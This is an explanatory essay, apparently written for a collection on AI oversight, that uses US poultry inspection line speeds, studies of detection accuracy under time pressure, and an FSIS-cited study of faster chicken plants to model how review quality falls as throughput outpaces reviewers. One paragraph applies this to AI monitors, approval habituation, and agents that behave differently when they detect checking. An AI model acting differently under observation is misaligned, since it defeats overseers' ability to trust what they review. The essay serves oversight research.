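# What happens to oversight quality when AI deployment outpaces its reviewers: evidence from faster food-inspection lines

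## How a slaughter line is inspected, and how it was sped up

In federally inspected poultry plants in the United States, a government inspector must look at every chicken carcass before the company can sell the meat. The inspectors work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), an agency of the Department of Agriculture, and stand at a fixed post beside a moving chain of hanging birds. At a plant permitted to run the chain at 175 birds a minute, a single inspector at the end of it sees a new bird about every third of a second. Under an older set of rules, which plants may still choose, each inspector checks at most 35 birds a minute, or about one every 1.7 seconds.

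The slaughter line is one instance of a wider problem. When the number of things to check grows faster than the staff who check them, each thing gets less time, some go unchecked, or a backlog builds up. Companies that build and deploy artificial intelligence now have this problem because their systems write code, run commands and generate reports far faster than people can read them. Meat and poultry inspectors have had it for decades, and the long argument over line speeds has produced a good deal of evidence. Carcasses differ from language model output in important ways, so the comparison does not always hold. But both settings can have too few reviewers for the number of items, and this is unusually easy to see on a slaughter line.

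### What the inspector looks for

The Poultry Products Inspection Act requires inspection of "the carcass of each bird processed", as quoted in FSIS's latest proposal on chicken, *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026). Inspecting only one carcass in ten would therefore break the law, even if the sample were well chosen.

The inspection procedure depends on which of several systems a plant has adopted. The older system most relevant here is the Streamlined Inspection System, which the Code of Federal Regulations describes in the section *Post-mortem inspection under Traditional Inspection, the Streamlined Inspection System (SIS)* (2022). By the time a bird reaches the inspector, the plant has killed it, plucked it and drawn out its organs, which stay with the carcass. A company employee presents the bird with its back to the inspector and its organs hanging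 consistently ahead of it or behind it. The inspector examines the outside, the inside and the organs, then passes the bird, passes it on condition that someone trims a defect, sends it for salvage or reprocessing, holds it for a veterinarian, or condemns it as unfit for food. A company helper beside the inspector marks carcasses with defects that the trimmers might otherwise miss.

Some of the faults concern health. FSIS allows no visible faeces on a carcass entering the chiller, and no carcass with septicaemia (infection of the blood) or toxaemia (toxins in the blood). Others, such as bruises, stray feathers or a leftover piece of windpipe, are closer to matters of quality. Inspectors can't see *Salmonella* or *Campylobacter*, two bacteria that make people ill from chicken, at any line speed, which is part of the case for moving inspectors off the line to do other checks.

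The Streamlined system also has a sampling stage. At random times no more than an hour apart, company staff pull ten birds off the line before the chiller and score them, and the inspector runs the same test on other samples. The Code of Federal Regulations assigns one point for up to five tiny specks on a bird and five points for an identifiable piece of the lower intestine. When the running total exceeds a set number, the plant has to retest and, if the birds still fail, rework them.

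### From 1.7 seconds to a third of a second

In *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014), FSIS explained that it based the limit of 35 birds a minute on field and work-measurement studies of its inspectors. It had concluded from them that one person could carry out the Streamlined procedure at up to that rate. Two inspectors on a line take alternate birds, which allows 70 a minute, and four allow 140. Adding inspectors therefore speeds up the line without reducing the time for each bird.

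The New Poultry Inspection System, which FSIS created in 2014, ended that link. It puts one inspector on the line, just before the chiller, and lets the line run at up to 140 birds a minute. Plants with a waiver from this limit may run at up to 175. The table gives the limits for young chickens, assuming that inspectors who share a line split the birds evenly.

| System | Birds per minute on the line | Inspectors on the line | Seconds per bird for each inspector |
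|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Inspection | 64 | 4 | 3.75 |
| New Line Speed Inspection System | 91 | 3 | 1.98 |
| Streamlined Inspection System | 140 | 4 | 1.71 |
| New Poultry Inspection System | 140 | 1 | 0.43 |
| New Poultry Inspection System, with waiver | 175 | 1 | 0.34 |

These times are the average intervals between birds, and an inspector doesn't have to divide attention evenly. An inspector can see birds coming and look longer at a doubtful one by spending less time on its neighbours. But at 175 birds a minute, nearly three go past during each second spent on one carcass. Plants do not always run at the limit. FSIS reported that the chicken plants in the pilot project for the new system averaged 131 birds a minute, or one every 0.46 seconds, although they were allowed to run at 175.

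FSIS accepted a quarter of the old time because, under the new system, company employees sort the birds before the inspector sees them. They remove the birds that ought to be condemned, trim and wash the rest, and send some for reprocessing. Removing obviously faulty items before they reach the official reviewer is called pre-sorting. The agency reasons that an inspector can judge each bird faster when the birds have already been sorted and trimmed and most will pass.

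The inspector at the end of the line also has less to examine, because the sorters check each carcass together with its organs and the inspector checks only the carcass. The plant has to keep track of which organs came from which bird, so that if the inspector condemns a carcass, its organs are condemned too. The plant also notifies the inspector in charge before each new flock so that inspectors can examine the organs for avian visceral leukosis, a tumour disease that shows there. Each bird must hang by both legs from a single shackle, with its back to the inspector and hardly swinging. The drop from 1.71 seconds to 0.43 therefore somewhat overstates the loss of scrutiny, because the longer time had to cover the body cavity and the organs as well.

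The 2014 rule also assigns each line a second inspector, who works away from it. This inspector checks samples of carcasses before they reach the online inspector and verifies the plant's sanitation and contamination controls. FSIS argued that this work does more for food safety than online inspection. The agency also expected to save about $22.8 million a year if all 219 plants in its calculation switched.

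The sorters are the weak point. They work for the company whose product they are throwing away, and the company decides how many of them to hire and train. Inspectors make the first official judgement on a bird under the Streamlined system, but under the new one they judge last, at speed, and see only birds that the sorters have already passed.

### How the limits moved

The new system grew out of a pilot that FSIS began in 1997 at twenty chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants. The pilot was called the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project, after hazard analysis and critical control points, a method in which a plant identifies where contamination could enter and monitors those points itself. Company staff did the sorting and government inspectors checked the result. From 2007, the chicken plants in the pilot could run at up to 175 birds a minute.

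In 2012 FSIS proposed a limit of 175 birds per minute for every chicken plant that adopted the new system. The final rule, issued in August 2014, set the limit at 140. After reading the public comments, FSIS first wanted to see whether plants outside the pilot could maintain process control, which it defines as a plant's food safety system consistently controlling hazards as intended. The twenty pilot plants kept their higher limit under waivers.

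Much of the argument over line speed has since rested on process control, meaning whether the plant keeps contamination down. The 35-bird limit was based instead on work-measurement studies of how long an inspector needs. A plant could control contamination very well while its inspector missed a large share of the few bad birds that came past, and its record would look fine as long as the sorting kept working.

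In September 2017 the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, petitioned for waivers that would let plants run at any speed at which they could maintain process control. FSIS refused in January 2018, but in the same reply it let plants outside the pilot apply for waivers to run at up to 175 birds per minute. An applicant needed a year under the new system, *Salmonella* results that met the agency's standard and a clean recent enforcement record. It also had to show that its new equipment or procedures would maintain or improve food safety. A plant with a waiver had to run at least one line above 140 birds per minute routinely, test for general bacterial counts every day and for *Salmonella* every week, and send in the results. The agency stopped taking applications in March 2020. According to FSIS, plants with waivers produced 33 percent of the country's young chicken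 in 2024.

In October 2019, a rule for pork plants created the New Swine Inspection System and removed the limit of 1,106 head per hour, or one carcass every 3.3 seconds, for plants that joined the system (FSIS, 2026). Those plants could set their own line speed as long as they maintained process control. The United Food and Commercial Workers Union sued, and on 31 March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down the removal of the limit as "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency had not given adequate reasons for it. FSIS had invited comments on worker safety but then failed to consider them. The rest of the rule survived, including a cut in the number of government inspectors that the union had also challenged.

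The court's objection concerned injuries to workers, not whether an inspector can examine a pig properly at higher speed. The limit took effect again on 30 June 2021. The following year FSIS granted waivers to six hog plants, with maximum speeds between 1,206 and 1,450 head per hour. At the highest speed, a carcass passes every 2.5 seconds. Those six plants slaughtered about 19 percent of US market hogs in 2024.

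The same union had sued over the chicken waivers in 2020, and that case ended in 2023 after the agency made the waivers conditional on data about worker safety. The resulting study came out in January 2025. According to FSIS's summary, the risk of muscle and joint disorders rose with the number of pieces each worker handled per minute but showed no association with the speed of the evisceration line. This was partly because faster plants put more people on the job or ran particular jobs more slowly. Online inspectors don't get extra help on faster lines, because the new system puts one on the line whether it runs at 100 birds a minute or 175.

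In February 2026 FSIS proposed two further rules, summarised in its *Constituent Update* (2026). The poultry proposal would let any chicken plant under the new system run at 175 birds a minute without a waiver, and would raise the limit for turkeys from 55 to 60. FSIS cites an analysis that found no significant increase in *Salmonella* at faster plants, and points to the inspector's power to slow the line. The proposal would also define maximum line speed by what an inspector can effectively inspect, which resembles the reasoning behind the 35-bird limit, but the number 175 comes from experience in the pilot and at plants with waivers, and many of those plants ran well below it. Plants would no longer have to do the extra testing that came with a waiver, though routine sampling before and after chilling would continue. FSIS also asked for comments on going above 175, since almost no country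 in the European Union sets a fixed limit.

The swine proposal would again remove the limit of 1,106. In both proposals, FSIS responds to the 2021 ruling by arguing that it has no authority to regulate the safety of plant workers. Both would also drop the yearly statement on worker safety that plants now submit.

Neither proposal had become final by early December 2026, so the limits of 140 chickens a minute and 1,106 pigs an hour still stand, as do the waivers from them. Comments closed on 20 April 2026. In early July, the National Chicken Council's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026) described the agency as still working toward a final rule on chicken. That same week, Johnson's *Meet USDA's top food safety official, Mindy Brashears* reported that Brashears planned to finalize the line-speed rules.

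### Counting what gets through

A small model makes it possible to compare a slaughter line with other kinds of checking. Throughput is the number of items that arrive for checking per unit of time. On a slaughter line it goes by the name of line speed, in birds per minute or head per hour. Prevalence is the share of faulty items among all items. The sampling rate is the share of all items that get any check, and sensitivity is the share of faulty items, among those checked, that the reviewer finds. An escape is a faulty item that passes, either because nobody checked it or because the check missed it. Then:

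escapes per hour = throughput × prevalence × (1 − sampling rate × sensitivity)

The number of faulty items arriving each hour is throughput times prevalence. The chance that a faulty item is checked and fails the check is the sampling rate times sensitivity, provided that whoever picks the items to check cannot tell beforehand which are faulty. Faulty items that are not checked, or that pass the check, go undetected.

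In a hypothetical example, one in every hundred birds reaching the inspector is faulty, and the inspector looks at every bird and finds 80 percent of the faulty ones. At 140 birds a minute, or 8,400 an hour, 84 faulty birds arrive each hour and the inspector misses about 17. At 175 a minute, 105 arrive each hour, and an inspector who still finds 80 percent misses 21, an increase of a quarter due to volume alone. If the shorter look at each bird also lowers the detection rate to 70 percent, the inspector misses about 32.

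Whether the inspector can stay as accurate depends on review capacity, the number of items the available reviewers can check per unit of time at a stated standard of care. By the Streamlined system's standard, one inspector can check 2,100 birds an hour. A line running at 175 birds a minute brings five times that many. With the staff fixed, the inspector could keep to 1.7 seconds a bird and check one in five, but then at least 84 of the 105 faulty birds would escape even if every check were perfect. The plant could instead hold the unchecked birds, and the backlog would grow by 8,400 an hour. Or the inspector could cut the time per item.

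The law doesn't allow inspectors to skip birds on a slaughter line, and a moving chain leaves almost no room for a backlog. Unless the line slows down, inspectors have to handle nearly all the extra work by spending less time on each bird. By the formula, this is often better than skipping birds. A hurried look at every bird catches more problems than a careful look at one in five, as long as the hurried look keeps more than a fifth of the careful look's sensitivity. Only measurement can show whether inspectors meet that condition.

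In the model, pre-sorting lowers the share of faulty birds among those that reach the inspector. Suppose the company's sorters remove nine of every ten faulty birds. At 175 birds a minute, only ten or eleven faulty ones an hour then reach the inspector, and an inspector who catches only half of them misses about five. That is far better than the 17 an hour that escaped from the slower line without sorters, and it is the best argument for the new system. If the sorters remove only half of the faulty birds, however, about 26 an hour escape, which is worse than under the old system. With these numbers, the two systems break even when sorters remove a little over two-thirds of the faulty birds. The inspector may also catch less than half, because the faulty birds that reach the end of the line are the ones a sorter has already missed, and they are probably harder to spot.

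The formula leaves out false alarms, which are sound items that a reviewer rejects or flags. They matter because a reviewer could reduce escapes to zero by rejecting everything. The formula also counts a stray feather and a case of blood poisoning as one escape each, whereas the ten-bird test at least gives different defects different weights.

The same quantities describe three kinds of work on AI. In red-teaming, testers deliberately search an AI system for harmful or unsafe behaviour, usually before release. The line is the succession of new models and versions that each need some of the testers' time. With an AI agent, a model that takes actions itself, such as running commands or editing files, the line is the stream of those actions. A monitor, which is a program and often itself a language model, scores the actions for risk, much as a plant's sorters go over the birds, and escalates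 some of them to a person. Where people approve the actions themselves, they risk habituation, meaning that they check less carefully after many uneventful approvals. An agent may also act differently when it detects that someone is checking, a problem that poultry inspection doesn't have. In human review queues, the line is the flow of incoming reports, for instance of software flaws or abusive content. Unlike carcasses on a chain, these reports can wait, so the pressure can turn into a backlog.

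## How detection falls as time per item shrinks

In the worked example above, an inspector's detection rate fell from 80 to 70 percent when the line sped up, but those numbers were hypothetical. To measure the real drop, researchers have to know which items are faulty and control how long inspectors have for each one. They have done this with oranges and microchips, and there are comparable measurements for X-ray images and computer code.

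### Search, then decision

The two main steps in visual inspection are searching for a possible fault and then deciding whether it is bad enough to reject the item. Search usually takes most of the time. According to Pasternak, Lidror and Engel (1989), in *The effect of the incidence of defect on orange inspection time*, an inspector's eyes rest on one spot for about a third of a second before jumping to another, and nearly all the information comes in during the rests. Each rest takes in only a limited area around the point of gaze.

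Suppose that area is a tenth of the object, and that the eyes land at random, even on places they have already been. The chance that one rest misses the fault is 0.9, so the chance that ten in a row miss it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. An inspector who never looked at the same place twice would cover the whole object in ten rests and miss nothing.

The general formula for random search follows from the same reasoning. Let T be the mean search time, the average time it takes to land on a fault that is there. In a very short interval dt, the chance of finding the fault is dt/T. This chance stays the same however long the search has gone on, because a random searcher doesn't avoid the places already covered. The chance of still having found nothing after time t is therefore (1 − dt/T) multiplied by itself t/dt times, which approaches exp(−t/T) as the intervals shrink. The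 chance of having found the fault is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

People search more systematically than the random-search model assumes, though not perfectly. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats random search as the lower bound on real performance and fully systematic search as the upper bound. Still, the random-search formula usually fits inspection data well.

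The formula gives steeply diminishing returns. An inspector who has time T for each item finds 63 percent of the faults. A second interval of length T adds 23 percentage points, and a third adds 9.

Faults also differ in how long they take to find. A hypothetical batch has equal numbers of obvious faults, which take one second to find on average, and subtle ones, which take ten. In the first second, the inspector finds 63 percent of the obvious faults and 10 percent of the subtle ones. Between the fifth second and the tenth, the inspector finds another 24 percent of the subtle faults, but fewer than 1 percent of the obvious ones are left to find. If a faster line cuts the time per item from ten seconds to five, nearly all the extra misses are subtle faults.

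Observers also miss more lung cancers on chest X-rays when they have less time. Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, showed four observers X-rays of 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. After a quarter of a second, the observers detected 70 percent of the obvious cancers and 30 percent of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 and 74 percent. These figures assume a false alarm on one healthy X-ray in five, so guessing would have detected 20 percent of the cancers.

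### Oranges on a roller table

Pasternak and colleagues ran 188 tests in an Israeli packing house, each with 1,000 oranges. Four experienced inspectors, working two to a table, removed defective fruit as it rolled past. An expert had already sorted the oranges into sound fruit, slightly defective fruit that a shop could still sell as second class, and fruit too defective to sell. The researchers had marked each group with a fluorescent dye. The inspectors didn't know that a test was under way. Afterwards the researchers used ultraviolet light to count the defective oranges among the accepted fruit.

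The researchers varied the time per item by loading more or less fruit onto the table, which moved at a constant speed. The last column below is calculated from their results, for a line on which 5 percent of the oranges have serious defects.

| Minutes per 1,000 fruit | Seconds per fruit | Serious defects found | Slight defects found | Serious defects missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9 | 0.83 | 72% | 38% | 60 |
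| 9.7 | 0.58 | 60% | 25% | 124 |
| 6.9 | 0.41 | 59% | 21% | 179 |
| 3.6 | 0.22 | 46% | 14% | 447 |

Cutting the time from 13.9 minutes to 6.9 doubles throughput. Twice as many seriously defective oranges arrive each hour, and the share that inspectors miss rises from 28 to 41 percent, so the number missed roughly triples, from 60 an hour to 179. At the fastest setting, throughput is nearly four times as high as at the slowest, and inspectors miss more than seven times as many serious defects.

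The inspectors also remove more seriously defective oranges per hour as the line speeds up, from about 156 at 13.9 minutes to about 256 at 6.9 minutes. A manager who counted only rejected fruit might conclude that inspection had improved.

The times per orange are close to the 0.34 to 0.43 seconds that an online poultry inspector has for each bird. But the detection rates don't transfer to poultry, because two people shared each orange table and saw many fruit at once, and 10 to 50 percent of the fruit was defective.

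Pasternak and colleagues then fitted the search formula to their results, with one extra parameter. With t in minutes per 1,000 fruit, the shares that the inspectors missed were

serious defects: 0.762 × exp(−0.0784t)

slight defects: 0.958 × exp(−0.0267t)

The rates in the exponents correspond to mean search times of about 0.8 seconds per fruit for a serious defect and 2.2 seconds for a slight one. The curves are within five percentage points of the measured averages at all four supply rates.

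The equations can't be extended much beyond the tested range. At t = 0, the first equation implies that inspectors would find 24 percent of serious defects without looking at the fruit. Real detection must fall to zero, so somewhere below 3.6 minutes it must drop faster than the fitted curve, and inspectors on a fast enough line would miss more than the equation predicts. The upper end is doubtful too. The second equation predicts that inspectors would find 95 percent of slight defects if they had 111 minutes per 1,000 fruit, eight times the longest period tested. Experiments with microchips suggest that detection would level off well before then.

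### Where extra time stops helping

Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973), in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, tested nine experienced inspectors at IBM who examined microchips through a microscope, normally for a few seconds each. Of the 990 chips, 18 percent had a visible fault. A pacing device held the inspectors to their normal speed, twice that speed, or a pace 1.5, 2 or 3 times slower.

The inspectors missed 16.4 percent of the faulty chips at the slowest pace, 23.2 percent at normal speed and 29.6 percent at double speed. The miss rate rose by a factor of 1.8 over a sixfold increase in speed. Nearly all the benefit of slowing down came from the first 50 percent of extra time, which cut misses to 16.5 percent. The inspectors found the slowest speeds tedious.

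The search formula alone can't produce these results. If the inspectors had missed 30 percent at the fastest speed only because they ran out of time to search, giving them six times as long should have cut the misses to below 0.1 percent. The inspectors were also too consistent. When the same person saw the same chip twice at the same speed, she changed her verdict on only 3 percent of chips, counting both sound and faulty ones. If the misses had depended on where her eyes happened to land, she would have changed it on about a third of the faulty chips, or 6 percent of all chips.

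Many of the remaining misses were probably decision errors. One type of fault was a tiny bead of solder that had lost too much volume. In an informal test with photographs, people passed 86 percent of the chips with borderline faults of this type. They were judging the beads by diameter, but a small loss of diameter means a much larger loss of volume, and looking for longer doesn't correct that mistake.

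The average also hides large differences between types of fault. For the easiest type, a gap too narrow at the chip's edge, inspectors missed about 5 or 6 percent at both normal and double speed. For the hardest types, where two features touched or one had become too thin, misses rose from 56 percent at normal speed to 86 percent at double speed. A plant that tested its inspectors mostly on easy faults could wrongly conclude that working faster doesn't make them miss more.

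A fuller formula includes a limit of this kind:

P(t) = c × (1 − exp(−(t − d)/T))

Here d is time not spent searching, and c is the ceiling, the share of faults that the inspector would recognise with unlimited time. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger fitted a model of this type to data from 416 airport screeners, who each viewed 40 X-ray images of bags, half containing a bomb. It explained about 80 percent of the variation in the average screener's results. Shortening the time per item makes the search less complete. Inspectors miss faults above the ceiling at any speed, and need better training or equipment to catch them. Screeners who had completed a training course found more of the bombs and took 5.7 seconds on average to report one, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. In *Detection or decision errors?*, eye-tracking showed that readers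 of chest X-rays had looked directly at most of the lung nodules, so many of their misses were failures to recognise what they saw.

Inspectors who keep looking find more things to be suspicious of. C. G. Drury, who developed much of this theory, found that slower inspection reduces misses but raises false alarms. In the airport data, trained screeners took 5.7 seconds to raise a correct alarm and 9.5 to raise a false one, so a time limit between the two would have cut off more false alarms than correct ones. Microchip inspectors wrongly rejected 1.8 percent of sound chips at double speed and 2.6 percent on average at the slower speeds, but this difference could be due to chance. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies in which the overall trade-off between speed and accuracy was similar across products.

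How long an inspector should look therefore depends on what an escape costs. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) sets the cost of time against the cost of errors, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does the same for people who check drafts written by AI. In a simplified version that ignores repairs and false alarms, let q be the prevalence of faults and C the cost of an escape in minutes. Checking an item for t minutes then costs t + q × C × exp(−t/T) on average, and this is lowest when

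t = T × ln(q × C / T)

Suppose the mean search time is five minutes and a missed fault takes ten hours to put right. If one draft in ten is faulty, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If one in a hundred is faulty, the best time is just under a minute, and below one in 120, checking isn't worth the time. In both of the first two cases, one in 120 drafts goes out with an undetected fault. As Lijo points out, better drafts make the work faster but don't reduce the errors that get through until the drafts are good enough to skip the check.

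The same holds for faster poultry lines, where pre-sorting plays the role of better drafts. If a plant used the whole gain to run its line faster, by this formula the same share of its birds would leave with an undetected fault as before, or a larger share if the remaining faults are harder to spot.

### From looking to reading

Hurrying has a similar effect on reading CT scans, which involves more judgement than sorting oranges. Five radiologists each read 12 scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed. The effect is large, but the test was very small, and one of the five radiologists did slightly better when rushed.

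Records from ordinary practice are much less clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports that radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT exams with errors and 25.0 minutes on the controls. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes data in which errors were associated with both longer reading times and busier shifts. Neither result shows that hurrying is harmless, because radiologists spend longer on difficult scans, which also produce more errors, and this can hide the benefit of the extra time.

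Differences between people can also obscure the effect of speed. When Schoonard and colleagues tracked the eyes of five microchip inspectors, the two most accurate were also the two fastest. An employer who compared staff might conclude that speed does no harm, even though each inspector would probably do worse if made to work faster. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether news items were true were right 74 percent of the time when they took more than 34 seconds, against 67 percent when they were quicker. They chose their own pace, so this doesn't establish that slowing the quicker ones down would have helped.

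In a formal code inspection, a small team reads a software program line by line and records the errors it finds. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) collects several results on inspection speed. In one set, from Russell (1991), inspectors found errors in 3.7 percent of lines when they covered 150 lines an hour, 1.5 percent at 450 lines an hour and 0.8 percent at 750.

Multiplying each rate by its speed gives 5.6, 6.8 and 6.0 errors an hour. Inspectors who went five times as fast covered five times as much code but found hardly any more errors per hour. The search formula predicts this when t is much smaller than T, because the chance of finding a fault is then roughly t/T. Halving the time per line halves the detection rate, so the number of faults found per hour stops rising as inspectors speed up. Faster work still turned up more defects per hour on the orange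 line, but it didn't in the code inspections, so nearly all the errors in the additional code would have been missed.

That conclusion assumes the code was equally bad at every speed. Russell's figures are errors found per line, and nobody knew how many errors the code contained. Teams may have slowed down because a program was full of mistakes. The same problem affects AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which covers 2,500 reviews at the technology company Cisco and comes from the vendor of the review software. It recommends reviewing no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, because reviewers above that speed found fewer defects per line. Some of them may have gone faster because the changes had little wrong with them.

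Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, dealt with part of this problem by allowing for each developer's ability. They analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Review speed still affected the share of defects removed. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code. Even careful reviewers therefore miss many defects, and Panko notes that individual inspectors usually find fewer than half of the errors in real code.

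More reviewers can make up for some of the lost time. Panko also reports figures from Weller (1993), in which teams of three found errors in 2.4 percent of lines when they prepared at under 200 lines an hour, and in 1.2 percent when they went faster. Teams of four that went faster found errors in 2.5 percent of lines, about the same as the slower teams of three.

### When an item needs understanding

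Anyone who looks at the right spot on an orange can see a blemish, but someone may read a faulty line of code several times and miss the error, because recognising it depends on knowing what the rest of the program does. The ceiling in the fuller formula therefore depends heavily on who is reading. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites Porter and colleagues, who found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they caught and that changes to the review process made almost no difference.

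Familiarity with the particular code seems to matter more than general experience. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that missed one in Google's Chromium OS project. The chance of catching a flaw rose with the time spent on the review and with how often the reviewer had already reviewed the same file. It fell when the change touched more directories. A reviewer's overall experience didn't help.

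Some faults have no location, so the search model doesn't apply to them. If a programmer forgot to check a password, for example, there is no faulty line to find. A reviewer has to work out what ought to be there and notice that it's missing.

Time pressure can also change what a reviewer does when unsure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application once promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

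The search formula works better where the reader only has to compare a document with its source. Lijo gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, short financial briefs that each contained one wrong figure, and limited how many lines of the underlying accounts it could look up. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped the most, as in human search. However, nine lookups covered every line, so the search could be complete. Deciding whether a figure was wrong was also trivial, since in a related test the model corrected the figure every time it looked up the right line. The test was small, with 25 briefs at each limit.

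Reviewers have to understand most written work before they can properly search it for faults. The standard method of code inspection includes a preparation stage for this. In the fuller formula this time is part of d, and it changes the best response to a heavier load. On a slaughter line d is close to zero, which favours a quick look at every bird. Suppose instead that a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a program change and then has a mean search time of another ten. With 20 minutes per change, the reviewer finds 63 percent of the faults, ignoring the ceiling. If the number of changes doubles and each gets ten minutes, the reviewer finds almost nothing beyond what is obvious at a glance. Reading half of the changes for 20 minutes each and leaving the rest unread would still catch 32 percent of the faults.

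## What data from faster slaughter plants show

Pasternak and colleagues could count the defective oranges their inspectors missed because an expert had graded every fruit beforehand. Poultry plants don't keep such a count. The plants and their regulators record how many birds are processed, which violations inspectors write up and how often a carcass tests positive for *Salmonella*, and both sides of the line-speed dispute have mostly had to argue from those records.

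### The study of 97 plants

FSIS's main published evidence that chicken plants can safely run at 175 birds a minute is a single paper, *Higher line speed in young chicken slaughter establishments* (Cox, 2021). Cox looked for a link between line speed and contamination at 97 of the 98 chicken plants that used the New Poultry Inspection System between July 2018 and July 2019, excluding one that reported no speeds.

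Once a week on each shift, the plant's veterinarian filled in a questionnaire on how many lines were running, for how long and how fast. FSIS inspectors sampled carcasses for *Salmonella* about once a week, and more often after a positive result. The agency also supplied its noncompliance records, which inspectors file when a plant breaks a rule, for instance by letting a bird with visible faeces enter the chiller.

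Cox first averaged each plant's results over the year and plotted *Salmonella* against line speed, with one point per plant. The correlation was 0.005, and the best straight line through the points was flat, at about 0.04 positive samples per plant per sampling day. Curved fits had a low, wide peak near 120 birds a minute, but a flat line was also within their margins of error.

The paper's other main method allows for differences between plants. A computer builds hundreds of decision trees, each of which predicts *Salmonella* from line speed and the other recorded variables. It then sets the speed to one value for every plant, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the predictions. Repeating this at each speed gives a curve of predicted *Salmonella*, which sloped slightly downwards above about 135 birds a minute. Cox reports similar downward curves for violations, including those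 for visible faeces and septicaemia or toxaemia, but doesn't show them. He also gives a rank correlation of −0.6 between speed and *Salmonella*. That figure seems to describe the fitted curve, since the plants' own averages were uncorrelated.

A research contract from the Department of Agriculture, FSIS's parent department, helped pay for the modelling approach. A collaboration with the Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University supported the software. Cox declared no conflicts of interest, and two anonymous referees reviewed the paper. The funding is a reason to look closely at the design, though the methods are standard and the software is free to use.

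Mindy Brashears, the department's head of food safety, said of the result, "It does help us", in Food Safety News' *Faster line speeds may not be the food safety issue some thought*. In the 2026 proposal, FSIS cites the paper as showing that neither *Salmonella* nor recorded violations were significantly higher at plants with waivers. The National Chicken Council (2026) urged the agency to finalise the rule quickly, arguing that plants would become more efficient without any loss of food or worker safety. Cox described the study more narrowly, telling the trade publication WATTAgNet that he had wanted to find out whether faster plants were riskier "when operating under the criteria required to obtain a line speed waiver".

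### What the comparison could detect

Positive samples are rare, so a flat trend across 97 plants is weaker evidence than it looks. At one sample a week and a rate of 4 percent, a plant has about two positives a year, and one more raises its rate by half. Pooling the plants helps only somewhat. If 30 plants ran fast and 67 did not, with 50 samples from each plant, the margin of error on the difference in rates would be about plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. If faster lines raised the rate from 4 percent to 5, an increase of a quarter, a study of that size would miss the effect more often than not.

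The real margin is probably wider, because *Salmonella* rates varied greatly from plant to plant for reasons Cox could not identify. He had no data on flock health, temperatures or inspection practices. None of the variables he did have, such as the number of birds slaughtered or condemned, predicted *Salmonella* either, so the null result for line speed is weak evidence about line speed in particular.

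The plants also covered only part of the relevant range of line speeds. A large group ran at exactly 140 birds per minute, and FSIS notes that several plants with waivers ran at between 140 and 160. An inspector has 0.43 seconds per bird at 140 and 0.38 at 160, only an eighth less. The study cannot show what happened when the new system reduced the inspector's time from 1.71 seconds to 0.43, because all the plants it compares had adopted that system.

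Selection is a more serious problem. Plants had to meet FSIS's *Salmonella* standard to get a waiver to run fast, so they were chosen partly by the outcome that Cox later measured. One of the twenty pilot plants failed the standard when FSIS reissued the waivers in 2018. Slower plants stayed in the comparison however bad their results were.

The fast plants should therefore have started with less *Salmonella* than the rest, yet the plants' averages don't differ by speed. The selection may have had little effect, or the fast plants may have started out cleaner and lost that advantage when they sped up. Comparing each plant before and after its waiver could have separated these explanations. Cox coded the weeks for that purpose but had too little data for a detailed analysis.

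Plants with waivers also had to test more often and act on bad results. They chose their own speed and, according to FSIS, considered their equipment, flock condition, number of trained sorters and ability to maintain process control. Some plants may therefore have run slowly because they had dirty flocks or too few sorters.

The decision trees can't fully correct for this. Only plants with waivers could legally run above 140 birds a minute, so drawing the curve required predicting what would happen at, say, 170 in plants that had never run that fast. Cox acknowledges that his results combine the effect of speed with whatever plants did to meet the waiver criteria. He suspects that unidentified variables explain the slight downward slope, but they could just as easily hide an upward one. His statement that faster lines "do not cause increased Salmonella risk" under the study's conditions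 goes further than this comparison can support.

FSIS answers that plants with waivers are a fair guide to what would happen under the proposed rule because they are all large, high-volume operations, like the plants most likely to speed up next. Its middle estimate is that 58 plants would speed up. It also relies on more than one year of data. Every month it checks the waiver plants' own test results against its samples. If more than 9.8 percent of a plant's *Salmonella* tests over a year are positive, FSIS verifies that the plant has found and corrected the cause.

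This addresses the plants' size but not their records or the conditions they had to meet. The new rule would drop the entry test and the extra testing, so the next 58 plants could include some that would not have received a waiver. The existing evidence supports the narrower conclusion that plants with good records can run somewhat above 140 under close supervision without a large rise in *Salmonella*.

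### Bacteria on the bird and faults the inspector misses

Even a perfect comparison of *Salmonella* rates would reveal little about whether inspectors miss more at higher speeds, because inspectors can't see bacteria. In *Scientific Opinion on the public health hazards to be covered by inspection*, a panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, reviewed poultry inspection (Bøtner, Broom and colleagues, 2012). The panel ranked *Campylobacter*, *Salmonella* and certain antibiotic-resistant bacteria as the most relevant biological hazards in poultry meat, and concluded that traditional visual inspection detects none of them.

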